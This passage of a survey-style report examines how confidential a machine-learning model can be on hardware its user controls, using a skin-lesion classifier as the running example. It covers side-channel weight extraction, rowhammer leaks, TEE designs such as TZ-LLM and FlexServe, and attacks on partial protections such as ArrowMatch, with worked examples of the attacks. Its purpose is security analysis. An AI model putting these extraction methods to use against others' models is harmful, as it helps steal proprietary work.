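That may be enough for a model of little value, but some models are worth the effort. Sun and colleagues cite a price of $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use models offline from Face++, a face-recognition company. If a lesion classifier were worth that much to a competitor, encrypting the file would probably not deter them.

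## Can a model be read from a chip's power use, emissions or memory?

Very small networks can be read from a chip's power use, emissions or memory, and larger ones can be read in part. Researchers have reverse-engineered networks of a few small layers on microcontrollers, the simple processors inside sensors and appliances, and have recovered several thousand weights from a GPU board. But according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026), no earlier attack is known to have recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device.

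These attacks matter most where an attacker can't copy the model file. Suppose the lesion company also sells a handheld skin camera that runs the classifier on a locked chip. The camera's owner can't read the chip's storage or memory, but they can open the case and take measurements while the chip classifies photographs.

### Why computation leaks

A chip stores numbers as bits, and moving or changing bits takes energy. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a microcontroller that resets its data wires to zero before each instruction. Loading a number therefore takes more power the more 1s it has in binary, so loading 15 (1111) takes more than loading 8 (1000). When a chip overwrites an old value with a new one, the power depends instead on how many bits change. The electric currents involved also produce electromagnetic emissions, which a probe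 held near the chip can pick up.

Timing depends on which operations the chip runs. On this microcontroller, ReLU took about 6 microseconds, the sigmoid function 189 and softmax 814, so an attacker could identify the function by timing it.

Software alone can exploit some leaks. A processor keeps recently used code and data in a fast memory called a cache. A program on the same machine can time how long a piece of shared code takes to load, and a short time means another program has just used it. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes attacks that reconstruct the structure of image networks by timing access to shared mathematical libraries in this way.

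### Recovering the architecture

The architecture is easier to recover than the weights, because a network runs its layers in order and each type of layer leaves a recognisable pattern. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (2018) used a network's total running time to infer how many layers it has. Maia and Xiao (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor on a graphics processor's power cable and recovered the network's detailed layout. *NeurObfuscator* (2021) describes an attacker who shares a cloud machine with the victim and has no special privileges. The attacker reverts the graphics processor's driver to an older version to regain access to profiling functions that time each operation.

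The most detailed result concerns Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip for running models on small devices. *TPUXtract* (2024) used the chip's electromagnetic emissions to recover each layer's type, size, filters and activation function. Earlier attacks failed on previously unseen models, a problem TPUXtract avoids by building its reference patterns during the attack. In tests on large image networks, including MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50, it recovered the layer settings with a reported accuracy of 99.91%, but it does not recover any weights.

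A thief who recovers only the architecture has an untrained network, often one whose design is already public. Recovering the architecture is still a useful first step, because the main attacks on weights in larger networks assume the attacker knows it. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, lists attacks that recovered the whole architecture but only some of the parameters.

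### Finding a weight by correlation

To find a weight, the attacker guesses its value, predicts how much power the chip would use if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with measurements. Suppose a secret weight is 3, 5 or 7, and the chip multiplies it by four inputs that the attacker knows. If the weight is 5 and the input is 3, the product is 15, which has four 1s in binary. The attacker counts the 1s in the product for every combination of possible weight and input, and records the chip's actual power use for each input, here in arbitrary units.

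| Known input | 1s in product if weight is 3 | 1s in product if weight is 5 | 1s in product if weight is 7 | Measured power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 15.7 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 17.8 |
| 19 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 22.1 |
| Correlation with power | 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.18 | |

The last row is the correlation coefficient

ρ = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

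where h is the predicted number of 1s, t is the measured power, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. The weight is 5, because only that column rises and falls with the power. The attacker doesn't need to know how much power a single bit uses, since correlation ignores the units and any constant background.

On a real chip, other activity hides most of the signal. The attacker therefore records many traces, each a measurement of power or emissions during one inference, and tests thousands of candidate weights.

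The chip adds each product to a running total:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

Once the attacker knows the first weight, they can calculate the first total and use it to test guesses for the second weight. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights. Guessing ten 16-bit weights one at a time takes at most 655,360 guesses, while guessing them all together could take up to 65,536¹⁰. After finishing a layer, the attacker calculates its outputs and uses them as the known inputs to the next layer.

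### From microcontrollers to GPUs

Batina and colleagues used this method on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit chip and a more modern 32-bit one. They opened the 8-bit chip's package and held an electromagnetic probe over it. About 1,000 traces were enough for each test on that chip, and they recovered weights to within about 0.01. The 32-bit chip needed twice as many measurements, which added roughly 20 seconds. They could count the neurons by looking at a trace, but the largest network they show had only 16 neurons in its hidden layers.

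One attempt recovered a weight of 0.89 as 0.890625. Weights are easier targets than cipher keys in this respect, because such a small error hardly affects a neural network, whereas a key with one wrong bit is useless. But a network may have millions of weights to recover, while a key is short.

GPUs are harder to measure because they run many calculations at once and their timing varies between runs. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked two Nvidia Jetson boards, which manufacturers build into cameras, drones and robots. They targeted EfficientNet, a widely used image classifier. They removed the heatsink, placed a probe between capacitors near the chip and recorded the chip's emissions with an oscilloscope taking 10 billion samples per second. To learn when each weight affects the emissions, they also used an identical board running weights they had chosen.

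| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format of the weights | 16-bit decimals | 8-bit whole numbers |
| Layers attacked | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align traces | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

EfficientNet has millions of parameters. Extracting a million weights at six minutes each would take eleven years of computing, though an attacker could divide the work among many machines. Horvath and colleagues say that they lacked the resources to extract the full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

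The 8-bit model was harder to attack in one way, because in its deeper layers the chip combines four weights in a single instruction. The attacker has to guess all four together, from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) candidates. An attacker who can set three of the four inputs to zero needs to guess only one weight at a time. Horvath and colleagues did this in a separate test on a single-layer network, but they don't know whether it works for layers deep inside a larger one.

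They also filled the 16-bit network with random weights instead of training it. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* includes realistic weights, depth and complexity among the conditions that no earlier attack had met. Mohammadi and colleagues credit an attack called NNLeak with extracting full models from an AI accelerator, so whether anyone has extracted a realistic model depends partly on what counts as realistic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* also reports that recovering weights raises difficulties that recovering cipher keys does not.

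Attackers may not need to extract every weight. *Kraken* (2026) points out that many developers start from an open model and adapt it with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical LoRA setting adds 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the table's size. At six minutes per weight, extracting these would take about nine months of computing, compared with almost two centuries for the full table. A language model has many such tables, so extracting all the added weights would still be a large project.

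*Kraken* also presents what it describes as the first analysis of a language model's emissions measured at a distance from the chip. This is a step towards extracting a language model's weights, but an attacker would still have to recover a large number of them. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses emissions to recover the text a model produces on a device, which threatens users' privacy more than the model's confidentiality.

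### Reading weights through memory faults

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that runs as an ordinary program on the same machine as the model, so it needs no measuring equipment. The attack uses a weakness of memory chips called rowhammer. Memory stores bits as electric charges in rows of cells, and reading one row very often can drain charge from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip.

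Whether a weak cell flips depends on the bits directly above and below it. The attacker gets the operating system to place part of the model in the row above a weak cell, and controls the weak cell's row and the row below. They store a 0 in the weak cell and a 1 below it, then read the outer rows repeatedly. If the cell flips, the model's bit above it is probably a 1. If it doesn't, the bit is probably a 0. The attacker only looks at their own memory, and the model keeps running normally.

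Rakin and colleagues focused on stealing the most significant bit of each 8-bit weight, which gives the weight's sign. They then trained a copy on about 8% of the original model's training photographs, using the stolen bits to limit the range of each weight. The table shows their results for ResNet-18, a network with 11 million weights, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column gives the original's accuracy on images that the attacker altered to fool the copy.

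| What the attacker has | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Original's accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture only | 72.7% | 73.6% | 62.6% |
| Bits from 3.9 days | 77.0% | 78.2% | 54.8% |
| Bits from 7.8 days | 85.4% | 87.0% | 12.5% |
| Bits from 10.4 days | 88.7% | 90.6% | 2.2% |
| The original model | 93.2% | 100% | 0.0% |

After 10.4 days the attacker had about 90% of the sign bits. The copy was 4.5 percentage points less accurate than the original, but almost as useful for making adversarial examples. The accuracy gap was wider on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten. A copy of a different network was 59.8% accurate on it, compared with 69.7% for the original.

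The experiment used a desktop processor with DDR3, an old type of memory, and 71% of the memory's pages had at least one weak cell. The attacker also has to know how the software arranges weights in memory. The attack shows what a shared machine can leak, but it is not a ready-made tool for stealing models, as Nayan and colleagues found when they tried it on real apps.

### What the defences cost

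Masking hides each weight behind a random number. To multiply an input x by a secret weight of 5, the chip might pick 12 and calculate 12x + (−7)x, then pick a different number next time. Neither product depends on the weight alone, so the simple correlation disappears. But the chip must do two multiplications instead of one and constantly generate random numbers. Functions such as ReLU are harder to mask, because the chip must find the sign of the total without adding the two parts together.

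Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications in each inference, so the attacker no longer knows which moment in a trace belongs to which weight. It suits chips that do one multiplication after another. According to *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), shuffling doesn't suit GPUs and TPUs, which do many multiplications at once, and masking needs hardware changes that a customer cannot make to a finished chip.

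Added noise makes each trace less informative, but an attacker can compensate by recording more traces. Doubling the noise generally quadruples the number required. Horvath and colleagues also suggest shielding the chip, or starting each running total at the layer's bias instead of zero. The attacker would then have to guess a weight and the bias together, which for 16-bit numbers means 2³² combinations. This change seems to add little overhead, but it doesn't work for the 8-bit format they tested.

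Kurian and colleagues developed a defence for the Edge TPU that needs no new hardware. They train several versions of each layer, with different weights but similar accuracy, and choose one at random for each inference. The Edge TPU cannot skip part of a program, so for convolutional layers it calculates every version and multiplies the unwanted results by zero. Protected models took between 2.6 and 5.6 times as long to run, and accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points.

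Kurian and colleagues measured leakage with a t-statistic, which compares traces from one fixed input with traces from random inputs. A value above 4.5 counts as detectable leakage. On a small digit classifier, using two versions per layer reduced the peak from 312 to 101 in the second layer, but only from 155 to 152 in the first. With eight versions trained to differ strongly, the values for most of the second layer fell below 4.5, though the peak stayed slightly above it. The first layer's peak was 42. They attribute the remaining leakage in the first layer to the inputs, which their defence does not protect.

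The second test understates the leakage because it used only 20,000 traces, compared with 100,000 in the first, and the t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of traces. With 100,000 traces, the second layer's peak would have been about 10. An attacker who recorded millions, as Horvath and colleagues did, would find even more leakage. The test also measures only whether leakage is detectable, not whether an attacker could recover weights from it.

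Microcontrollers are the easiest chips to measure and have the least computing power to spare for defences. A 2024 survey by Huckelberry and colleagues, cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, found that masking and other robust defences require too much computation for models on microcontrollers. The survey considers some measures practical, including secure boot, which makes a chip run only approved software. Secure boot helps against an attacker installing a program that copies the model, but it doesn't hide the chip's emissions.

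### Who could carry out such an attack

To get the weights from the lesion company's camera, a thief would have to buy one, open it and record traces for days. They would also need an oscilloscope, a suitable probe, an identical board to practise on, and experience in signal processing and reverse engineering. Few thieves would do this for the phone app, because they can copy its model from storage or memory.

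The attacker only has to extract the weights once, because all cameras with the same software contain the same weights. Nvidia acknowledged the findings of Horvath and colleagues and recommends that users prevent physical access to their devices. A hospital can keep strangers away from its cameras, but this advice doesn't protect the lesion company from a competitor who buys one. If the company sent all its cameras a newly trained model, the competitor would have to repeat the attack to get the new weights, but their existing copy would still work.

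## What can confidentiality mean on hardware the user controls?

On hardware the user controls, a model counts as confidential if the user can run it but can learn no more about it than its outputs reveal. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets this goal for a system that protects models on phones and laptops. The paper assumes that the attacker controls the operating system, the graphics processor and all ordinary memory, and can run the model on any input as often as they like. The goal is that such an attacker can learn no more from n uses of the model than someone could learn by sending the same n inputs to an API that returns the same outputs.

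How well this protects the model depends on how much its outputs reveal. Amulet gives the user only the final label, which reveals less than the confidence scores would. An attacker can still train a student model on the labels, and no protection of this kind prevents that.

### What perfect protection leaves open

Extraction through queries is in some ways easier on a phone than through an API. The lesion company can charge for API requests, cap them, look for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. It can't see what happens on a phone without a network connection. If the app takes 20 milliseconds per photograph, an attacker can label 50,000 photographs in about 17 minutes.

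An attacker also pays no fee per query when the model runs on their own device. Ito and colleagues' label-only attack on a tiny network would have cost about $53 million in API fees. If a phone could run that network 10,000 times a second, the attack's 106 billion queries would take about four months and cost little more than the electricity.

Protected software on the phone could enforce a limit itself. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) suggests an expiry date or a maximum number of inferences. In its design, the phone fetches the model from the provider each time the protected software starts, so a user who restarts it to reset the count has to contact the provider again. An app that works entirely offline would need a stored counter that the user cannot set back. Even then, the limit would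 apply to each phone separately, so an attacker could run more inferences by using several phones.

Query access also reveals something about the training data. Abdollahi and colleagues tried to tell whether particular images were in the training sets of two image classifiers, with full access to the model and then with only the labels it outputs. Hiding the parameters reduced the attack's success rate by an average of 8.3 percentage points, according to the paper, although the 18 comparisons in its results average 8.6. With labels alone, the success rate still ranged from 50%, which is probably no better than guessing, to 86%.

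### What each method assumes

The main ways to protect a model on a device differ in what they require the attacker not to do.

| Method | What it assumes | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption at rest | The attacker does not read memory while the model runs | About a second to decrypt 8 GB |
| Obfuscated code and model files | The attacker will not spend the time to decipher them | Little, if only names and formats change |
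| Licence checks, parameters locked to one device | The attacker cannot alter the app or extract the device's key | Usually one check or key operation at the start |
| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | The chip and the trusted software have no exploitable flaws, and the attacker does not attack the hardware | From a few percent to many times the running time |
| Computation on encrypted data | The encryption scheme is secure | Too high for most models on a device |

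Decryption is fast even for a large model. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, decrypted the 8 GB of parameters in the language model Llama-3-8B in 0.9 seconds on a development board. Decrypting while the model is calculating slows the calculation, because both tasks compete for the processor and memory. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexServe*, found a slowdown of about 18%.

Obfuscation makes the model and its code hard to read, for example by renaming layers or using an unfamiliar file format. The processor must still follow the instructions, so a patient attacker can follow them too. Locking the parameters to one device means encrypting them with a key that only that device holds. A copied file is then useless elsewhere, but the original device still decrypts the parameters to run the model.

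Computation on encrypted data needs no trusted hardware. In Paillier's encryption scheme, for example, anyone can combine an encrypted weight of 5 with a known input of 3 to get an encrypted 15, without learning the weight:

E(5)³ = E(15)

Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted sum of the originals, so the scheme can handle the multiplications and additions in a layer. It cannot apply ReLU, which depends on whether the encrypted total is negative. With a common key length, it also turns each 8-bit weight into a 4,096-bit number, so an 8 GB model would take up about 4 TB. Newer schemes pack many numbers together and can do more kinds of calculation, but Wang and colleagues still expect a large slowdown, particularly on phones.

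Even on a faster phone, the answer would come out encrypted. The key that decrypts the answer could also decrypt the model, so the lesion company would have to keep the key off the phone and decrypt each answer on its own server. The app would then no longer work offline, and the company could just as well run the model on the server.

### How a TEE runs a model

Most phones have a TEE based on Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor's work between a secure environment and an ordinary one. *Aster* (2024) describes how the hardware marks every memory access with the environment it comes from and uses that mark to decide whether to allow the access. Android runs in the ordinary environment, while small programs called trusted applications run in the secure one, under their own operating system. With a TEE that supports remote attestation, the lesion app could work as follows.

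1. Secure boot: when the phone starts, each piece of software checks the signature on the next before running it. If someone has altered the TEE's software, the phone refuses to load it.
2. Isolation: the hardware reserves memory for the TEE and blocks Android, ordinary apps and other components from reading it.
3. Attestation: the TEE sends the company a signed report identifying the software it is running. The company checks the signature and compares the software with the version it expects.
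4. Key release: the company sends the model's decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The encrypted model itself can pass through Android, because it is useless without the key.
5. Inference: the TEE decrypts the model, receives a photograph from the app and runs the calculation in protected memory.
6. Output: the TEE returns the label to the app. It erases the parameters before giving any of its memory back to Android.

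Attestation matters most to the company, because the attestation report is its only evidence that the key will go to a real TEE rather than to a program on an attacker's laptop.

TZ-LLM, the system that Wang and colleagues built, keeps the model's key on the device, so it doesn't need to contact a server for each use. The model's key is encrypted with another key that the hardware protects. The TEE's operating system decrypts the model key and makes it available only to the trusted application that runs the model.

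An app developer cannot simply install such an application. In FlexServe, for example, the device vendor must sign it, so the lesion company would probably need an agreement with each phone maker.

### A whole language model inside TrustZone

TrustZone suits small tasks such as storing keys. Abdollahi and colleagues give a memory limit of 32 MB for OP-TEE, an open-source TEE operating system, while Llama-3-8B needs about 8 GB even with its parameters compressed to 8 bits each. A phone can't permanently reserve that much memory without leaving too little for other apps, so the TEE has to take the memory when the user asks a question and return it later.

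Wang and colleagues first measured the obvious approach. Starting the software took 2.3 seconds, finding memory took up to 4.2 seconds, and reading and decrypting the file brought the total delay to 11.6 seconds. The main processor then took 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens. Phones usually have a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip for this kind of calculation, but reserve it for the ordinary environment.

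Finding memory to protect is slow because TrustZone can protect only eight regions, each an unbroken block, and Android has to move its scattered data out of the way. TZ-LLM hides most of this delay by preparing later layers while it computes earlier ones, since a language model always uses its layers in the same order. After answering, it can keep the first layers in protected memory so that the next answer starts sooner. It releases the last layers first, so the remaining block stays unbroken.

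To use the NPU, TZ-LLM splits the driver, the software that controls the chip. The full driver has about 60,000 lines of code, and a flaw in any of them could expose the TEE if the driver ran there. Wang and colleagues leave it in the ordinary environment, where it schedules the NPU's work, and put about 1,000 lines in the TEE to run the protected calculations. When the model's turn comes, the TEE blocks Android from controlling the NPU, waits for any calculation in progress to finish, and only then gives the NPU access to the parameters. If it gave access earlier, an attacker's unfinished calculation could copy the parameters.

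They tested four language models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on a development board with a phone-like processor.

| What they measured | Compared with an unprotected model | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to first token, three sets of realistic tasks | loaded from storage | 5.2–28.3% |
| Time to first token, 128-token prompts | loaded from storage | 22.2–55.3% |
| Time to first token, 512-token prompts | already in memory | 13.0–18.9% |
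| Time to first token, worst case | already in memory | overhead of up to 8.5× |
| Speed of writing the answer | either | 1.3–4.9% |

Compared with loading an unprotected model from storage, protection slows medium-length prompts the most. With a short prompt, the phone spends most of its time reading the file and can decrypt and move memory meanwhile. With a long prompt, it can do this while the NPU calculates. The 8.5× figure includes the time needed to load the model as well as to protect it, but a user who asks short questions would still notice the delay. Once the answer begins, the slowdown is small enough for everyday use.

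Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory, side channels and attacks on the encryption itself from their threat model. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so an attacker might recover parameters with a cold-boot attack, which reads data that lingers in memory chips after the power goes off. TZ-LLM also reveals to Android the size of each block of parameters and the duration of each NPU calculation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these may disclose the model's structure, though not its parameter values. TZ-LLM therefore falls slightly short of the strict definition even against the attacks it covers, because a customer with only query access would not see these details.

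### Smaller memory pages and protected virtual machines

FlexServe, by Wu and colleagues, avoids the search for unbroken blocks of memory. A small program beneath Android controls which memory pages Android can reach, and blocks its access to those that hold the model. Allocating 8 GB took 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for an unbroken block. Without cached parameters, the first token arrived on average 1.85 times as fast as in a TrustZone system that, like TZ-LLM, overlaps loading with calculation and uses the NPU. The protected model generated its answers 3% more slowly on average than an unprotected one.

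Wang and colleagues had considered this approach and rejected it. In their tests, the extra page checks slowed ordinary apps by 2% on average and 9.8% at worst while the protection was on. Other chips in the phone can also bypass the checks and read memory directly. FlexServe turns the protection off when no protected model is running and blocks the other chips separately, but this adds about 4,500 lines of code that the model's owner has to trust.

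FlexServe also excludes physical attacks and side channels. Wu and colleagues assume that the phone starts with an unmodified operating system, which an attacker compromises later. This assumption does not cover an owner who starts the phone with a modified operating system.

Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds protected virtual machines called realms. A realm can be much larger than a typical TrustZone application, and the hardware prevents even TrustZone's secure environment from accessing the realm's memory. A flaw in an unrelated trusted application would therefore not expose a model in a realm.

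Abdollahi and colleagues ran eight whole models in realms, from small image classifiers to a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Inference took 17% to 22% more instructions than in an ordinary virtual machine. They counted instructions in Arm's simulator because no CCA hardware existed at the time, and the simulator does not predict running time. *GuaranTEE* (2024) had earlier counted 63% more instructions for one of the same image models. *CAEC* (2025) also ran language models in realms. It still used the simulator to check that its design worked, and measured speed on a board without CCA.

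These percentages also exclude the slowdown from running without an accelerator. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, a realm's protection covers the main processor but does not by itself extend to a separate graphics processor's memory, though research prototypes have connected accelerators to realms. On Wang and colleagues' board, the NPU read prompts 12.5 times as fast as the main processor, so a realm that cannot use the NPU would lose far more than 22%.

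Amulet instead lets the graphics processor work on disguised parameters in ordinary memory. A model protected this way took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as an unprotected one. Mao and colleagues report that this was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in their TEE, which implies that running everything there took very roughly 20 to 40 times as long as running without protection. Their result and the 3% from FlexServe show that how much a TEE slows a model down depends heavily on whether it can use the device's accelerator.

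### How TEEs fail on phones

All these systems rely on the TEE's own software, which has flaws. *TÄMU* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 67 trusted applications from four phone TEEs by feeding them large numbers of generated inputs, and found 17 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 11 of the applications. The makers keep most of this code secret, which limits outside testing, and the results suggest that the makers' own testing misses flaws too.

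One common flaw lets an ordinary app misuse a trusted application's privileges. The app gives the trusted application the address of memory that the app is not allowed to read, and the trusted application reads or changes that memory. *MATEE* (2026) reports that attackers can bypass the checks against this in two commercial phone TEEs, QSEE and Kinibi, but not in OP-TEE. The direct victim is usually Android or another app, so a model's owner has more to fear from a flaw that gives an attacker control of the application holding the model or of the TEE's operating system.

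Attackers can also use software to disturb the hardware. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes CLKSCREW, an attack that changes the processor's voltage and frequency to cause errors in calculations inside TrustZone, then extracts secret keys from those errors. Other attacks on TrustZone measure the timing of its cache use or flip bits in memory.

A flaw in secure boot can undermine the protections that depend on it. In 2026, security researchers at Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency hardware wallets, connected a CMF Phone 1 to a laptop and broke its basic protections within 45 seconds, Android Authority reports. The attack works before Android starts. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a flaw in the secure boot of MediaTek's processors let the researchers extract the keys that encrypt the phone's storage. It adds that the flaw could affect other security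 software that relies on a secret value from the same boot process. A model key derived from that value would be at risk, although neither account describes anyone reading a model from the TEE.

### Which attacks on servers carry over

In 2025, several research teams broke server TEEs with an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built one from second-hand parts for under $1,000 and used it to attack recent Intel and AMD processors. KU Leuven says the module its researchers used in their attack, Battering RAM, cost less than 50 euros.

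These processors encrypt their memory, but the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of both attacks. An attacker who has worked out what an encrypted value stands for can recognise it when it reappears. Chuang and colleagues watched an Intel processor sign an attestation report, matched the encrypted values it read to ones it had written earlier, and recovered a secret attestation key. With that key, they could make an unprotected computer pass as a genuine TEE. A company that trusted that computer's report would send the model's decryption key to the attacker.

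Intel says it does not promise that its memory encryption will prevent attacks with an interposer, and it does not plan to list them as a vulnerability. It recommends an integrity check, available on some of its processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update. Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract a secret that underlies attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

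An attacker couldn't use the same interposers on a phone, because its memory is soldered to the board or stacked on the processor and has no slot. But TrustZone has no built-in memory encryption, so an attacker who reached the memory connections could read the parameters unencrypted. Encrypting a phone's memory would help less if identical data still produced identical ciphertext. Intel's older TEE for consumer computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted these attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its effect on performance.

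The remedies for servers apply even less well to phones. Cloud customers can ask for proof that a machine is in a guarded data centre, or accept only particular processors they know to be there. The lesion company can do neither, because its app runs on phones that customers take home. It can refuse phones with known flaws, but it is still exposed to the least secure phone it accepts.

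## Does protecting only part of the model work?

Researchers have broken most of the partial protections they have attacked, and models based on public ones are the easiest targets. Developers often fine-tune a public model, which means training it further on their own data. If the lesion company did this, a thief could download the same public model and know roughly what the protected one looks like.

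Designers use partial protection because an ordinary TEE has little memory and usually can't use the device's accelerator. Mature TEEs for graphics processors (GPUs) exist mainly on recent Nvidia server chips, according to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). Partitioning keeps a small secret inside the TEE, while the GPU does most of the arithmetic outside it. The attacks below assume that the TEE is flawless and that the attacker can read everything outside it.

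### Hiding some of the layers

DarkneTZ (2020) runs a network's last layers inside the TEE and leaves the others readable. According to a comparison by Mao and colleagues, Serdab hides the first layers, and AegisDNN hides some middle layers. In each case, a thief who copies the readable layers gets only part of the network.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can complete the model by filling the gap with the matching layers of the public model and retraining briefly. For the lesion classifier, the attacker would copy the readable layers from the phone, take the missing ones from the public image model, and train the combination on a few photographs labelled by the app. Little retraining is needed because the readable layers already contain much of what the company's training added.

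Other designs hide individual weights. NNSplitter (2023) replaces about 0.002% of a model's weights (about 200 in a model of 10 million) with wrong values, and the TEE corrects the results. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) explains how an attacker can find the replacements. Trained weights sorted by size form a smooth curve, but the replacements form clusters that stand out from it. The attacker then retrains only those weights.

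Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy, TEESlice, which separates the public and private parts of the model before training. The public model stays unchanged outside the TEE, and small added parts, which run inside it, are trained on the company's data. An attacker who copies everything outside gets only what was already public. The TEE must also disguise the data it exchanges with the GPU, or the attacker could work out the private parts from their inputs and outputs.

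A company with a finished model has to train again to use TEESlice, and this can raise or lower the model's accuracy. In tests by Mao and colleagues on the CIFAR-100 photographs, accuracy with TEESlice fell from 74.7% to 71.5% for ResNet-18 and rose from 55.6% to 60.1% for AlexNet, an older image network.

### Disguising the weights

The alternative is to disguise all the large tables of weights before giving them to the GPU. Soter (2022) multiplies a layer's weights by a secret number. ShadowNet (2023) transforms the weights of convolutional layers and adds noise to their inputs. In both, the TEE undoes the disguise after each multiplication.

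For example, a layer might have three inputs and three units, with each unit's weights forming a column. The private columns are A = (4, 1, 2), B = (1, 3, 1) and C = (−2, 2, 1). The TEE multiplies them by the secret numbers 2, 4 and 3, then puts them in the secret order C, A, B. The GPU receives the columns (−6, 6, 3), (8, 2, 4) and (4, 12, 4).

For the input (1, 1, 2), the GPU returns 6, 18 and 24. The TEE restores the order to 18, 24, 6 and divides by 2, 4 and 3. The result is 9, 6 and 2, exactly what the private weights would have given. In general, with W for the weights, D for the scaling, Π for the reordering and X for the input,

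disguised weights = W·D·Π

X·W = (X · disguised weights) · Π⁻¹ · D⁻¹

This takes the TEE little computation. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 units, the TEE does 768 divisions per input vector, while the GPU does 589,824 multiplications.

But scaling a column doesn't change its direction, and fine-tuning usually changes it only slightly. Suppose the public model's columns are (5, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (−2, 3, 1). The attacker compares directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for columns that point the same way, whatever their lengths:

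cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

| Public column | Disguised (−6, 6, 3) | Disguised (8, 2, 4) | Disguised (4, 12, 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: (5, 1, 1) | −0.45 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| B: (1, 2, 1) | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| C: (−2, 3, 1) | 0.98 | −0.17 | 0.64 |

The attacker reads the secret order from the highest value in each row, then shrinks each disguised column to the length of its public counterpart. For A this gives about (4.5, 1.1, 2.3) instead of (4, 1, 2), which is exactly the right direction but 13% too long. A little training on the model's answers corrects the lengths. *Game of Arrows* (2025) introduced this attack as ArrowMatch and, according to Liu and colleagues, showed that five widely used designs were vulnerable to it.

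### Masks the TEE can afford

To change the directions, a designer has to add something to the weights. If the TEE added an independent random number to every weight, an attacker reading the GPU's memory would learn nothing useful. But the TEE would then have to calculate what those random numbers contributed to each result, which takes as many multiplications as the layer itself. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-defeating. Designers therefore use masks with a simple structure, which attackers try to find.

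TransLinkGuard (2024), a design for language models, reorders weights without changing their values. At one point in each layer, the TEE adds noise to the data and reorders it, so that an attacker with access to the GPU can't work out the order by comparing the data before and after. The TEE later subtracts the noise's effect. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) examines the shortcut that makes this practical. The TEE computes a fixed set of noise vectors and their effects once, then mixes them in random proportions for each use.

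If the set has ten vectors, the noise can vary in only ten independent ways, even if each vector contains thousands of numbers. An attacker who watches enough uses can work out what those ten ways are, and from them the secret order. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, without a public model to compare it with. Soter and TSQP, a 2025 design for quantised models, use hidden test inputs to check that nobody has tampered with the GPU's results. A related attack defeats this check.

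GroupCover mixes convolution kernels (the small weight tables of a convolutional layer) so that they conceal one another. Its designers also found the clusters that reveal replaced weights. Zheng and colleagues assess GroupCover inconsistently, since they write that it balances security and overhead better than its rivals but rate its security low in their comparison table.

### ArrowCloak and the shared direction

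*Game of Arrows* also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which scales each column, adds a different multiple of one shared secret vector v, and reorders the columns. In the example, if v is (0, 0, 10) and the TEE adds −2, 3 and −1 times v to the scaled columns A, B and C, they become (8, 2, −16), (4, 12, 34) and (−6, 6, −7).

Public column A now resembles disguised B (0.35) more than disguised A (0.28), so ArrowMatch matches it to the wrong column. The TEE can still easily restore the correct results. It multiplies the input by v once, which gives 20, subtracts −2, 3 and −1 times 20 from the three results respectively, and then undoes the scaling.

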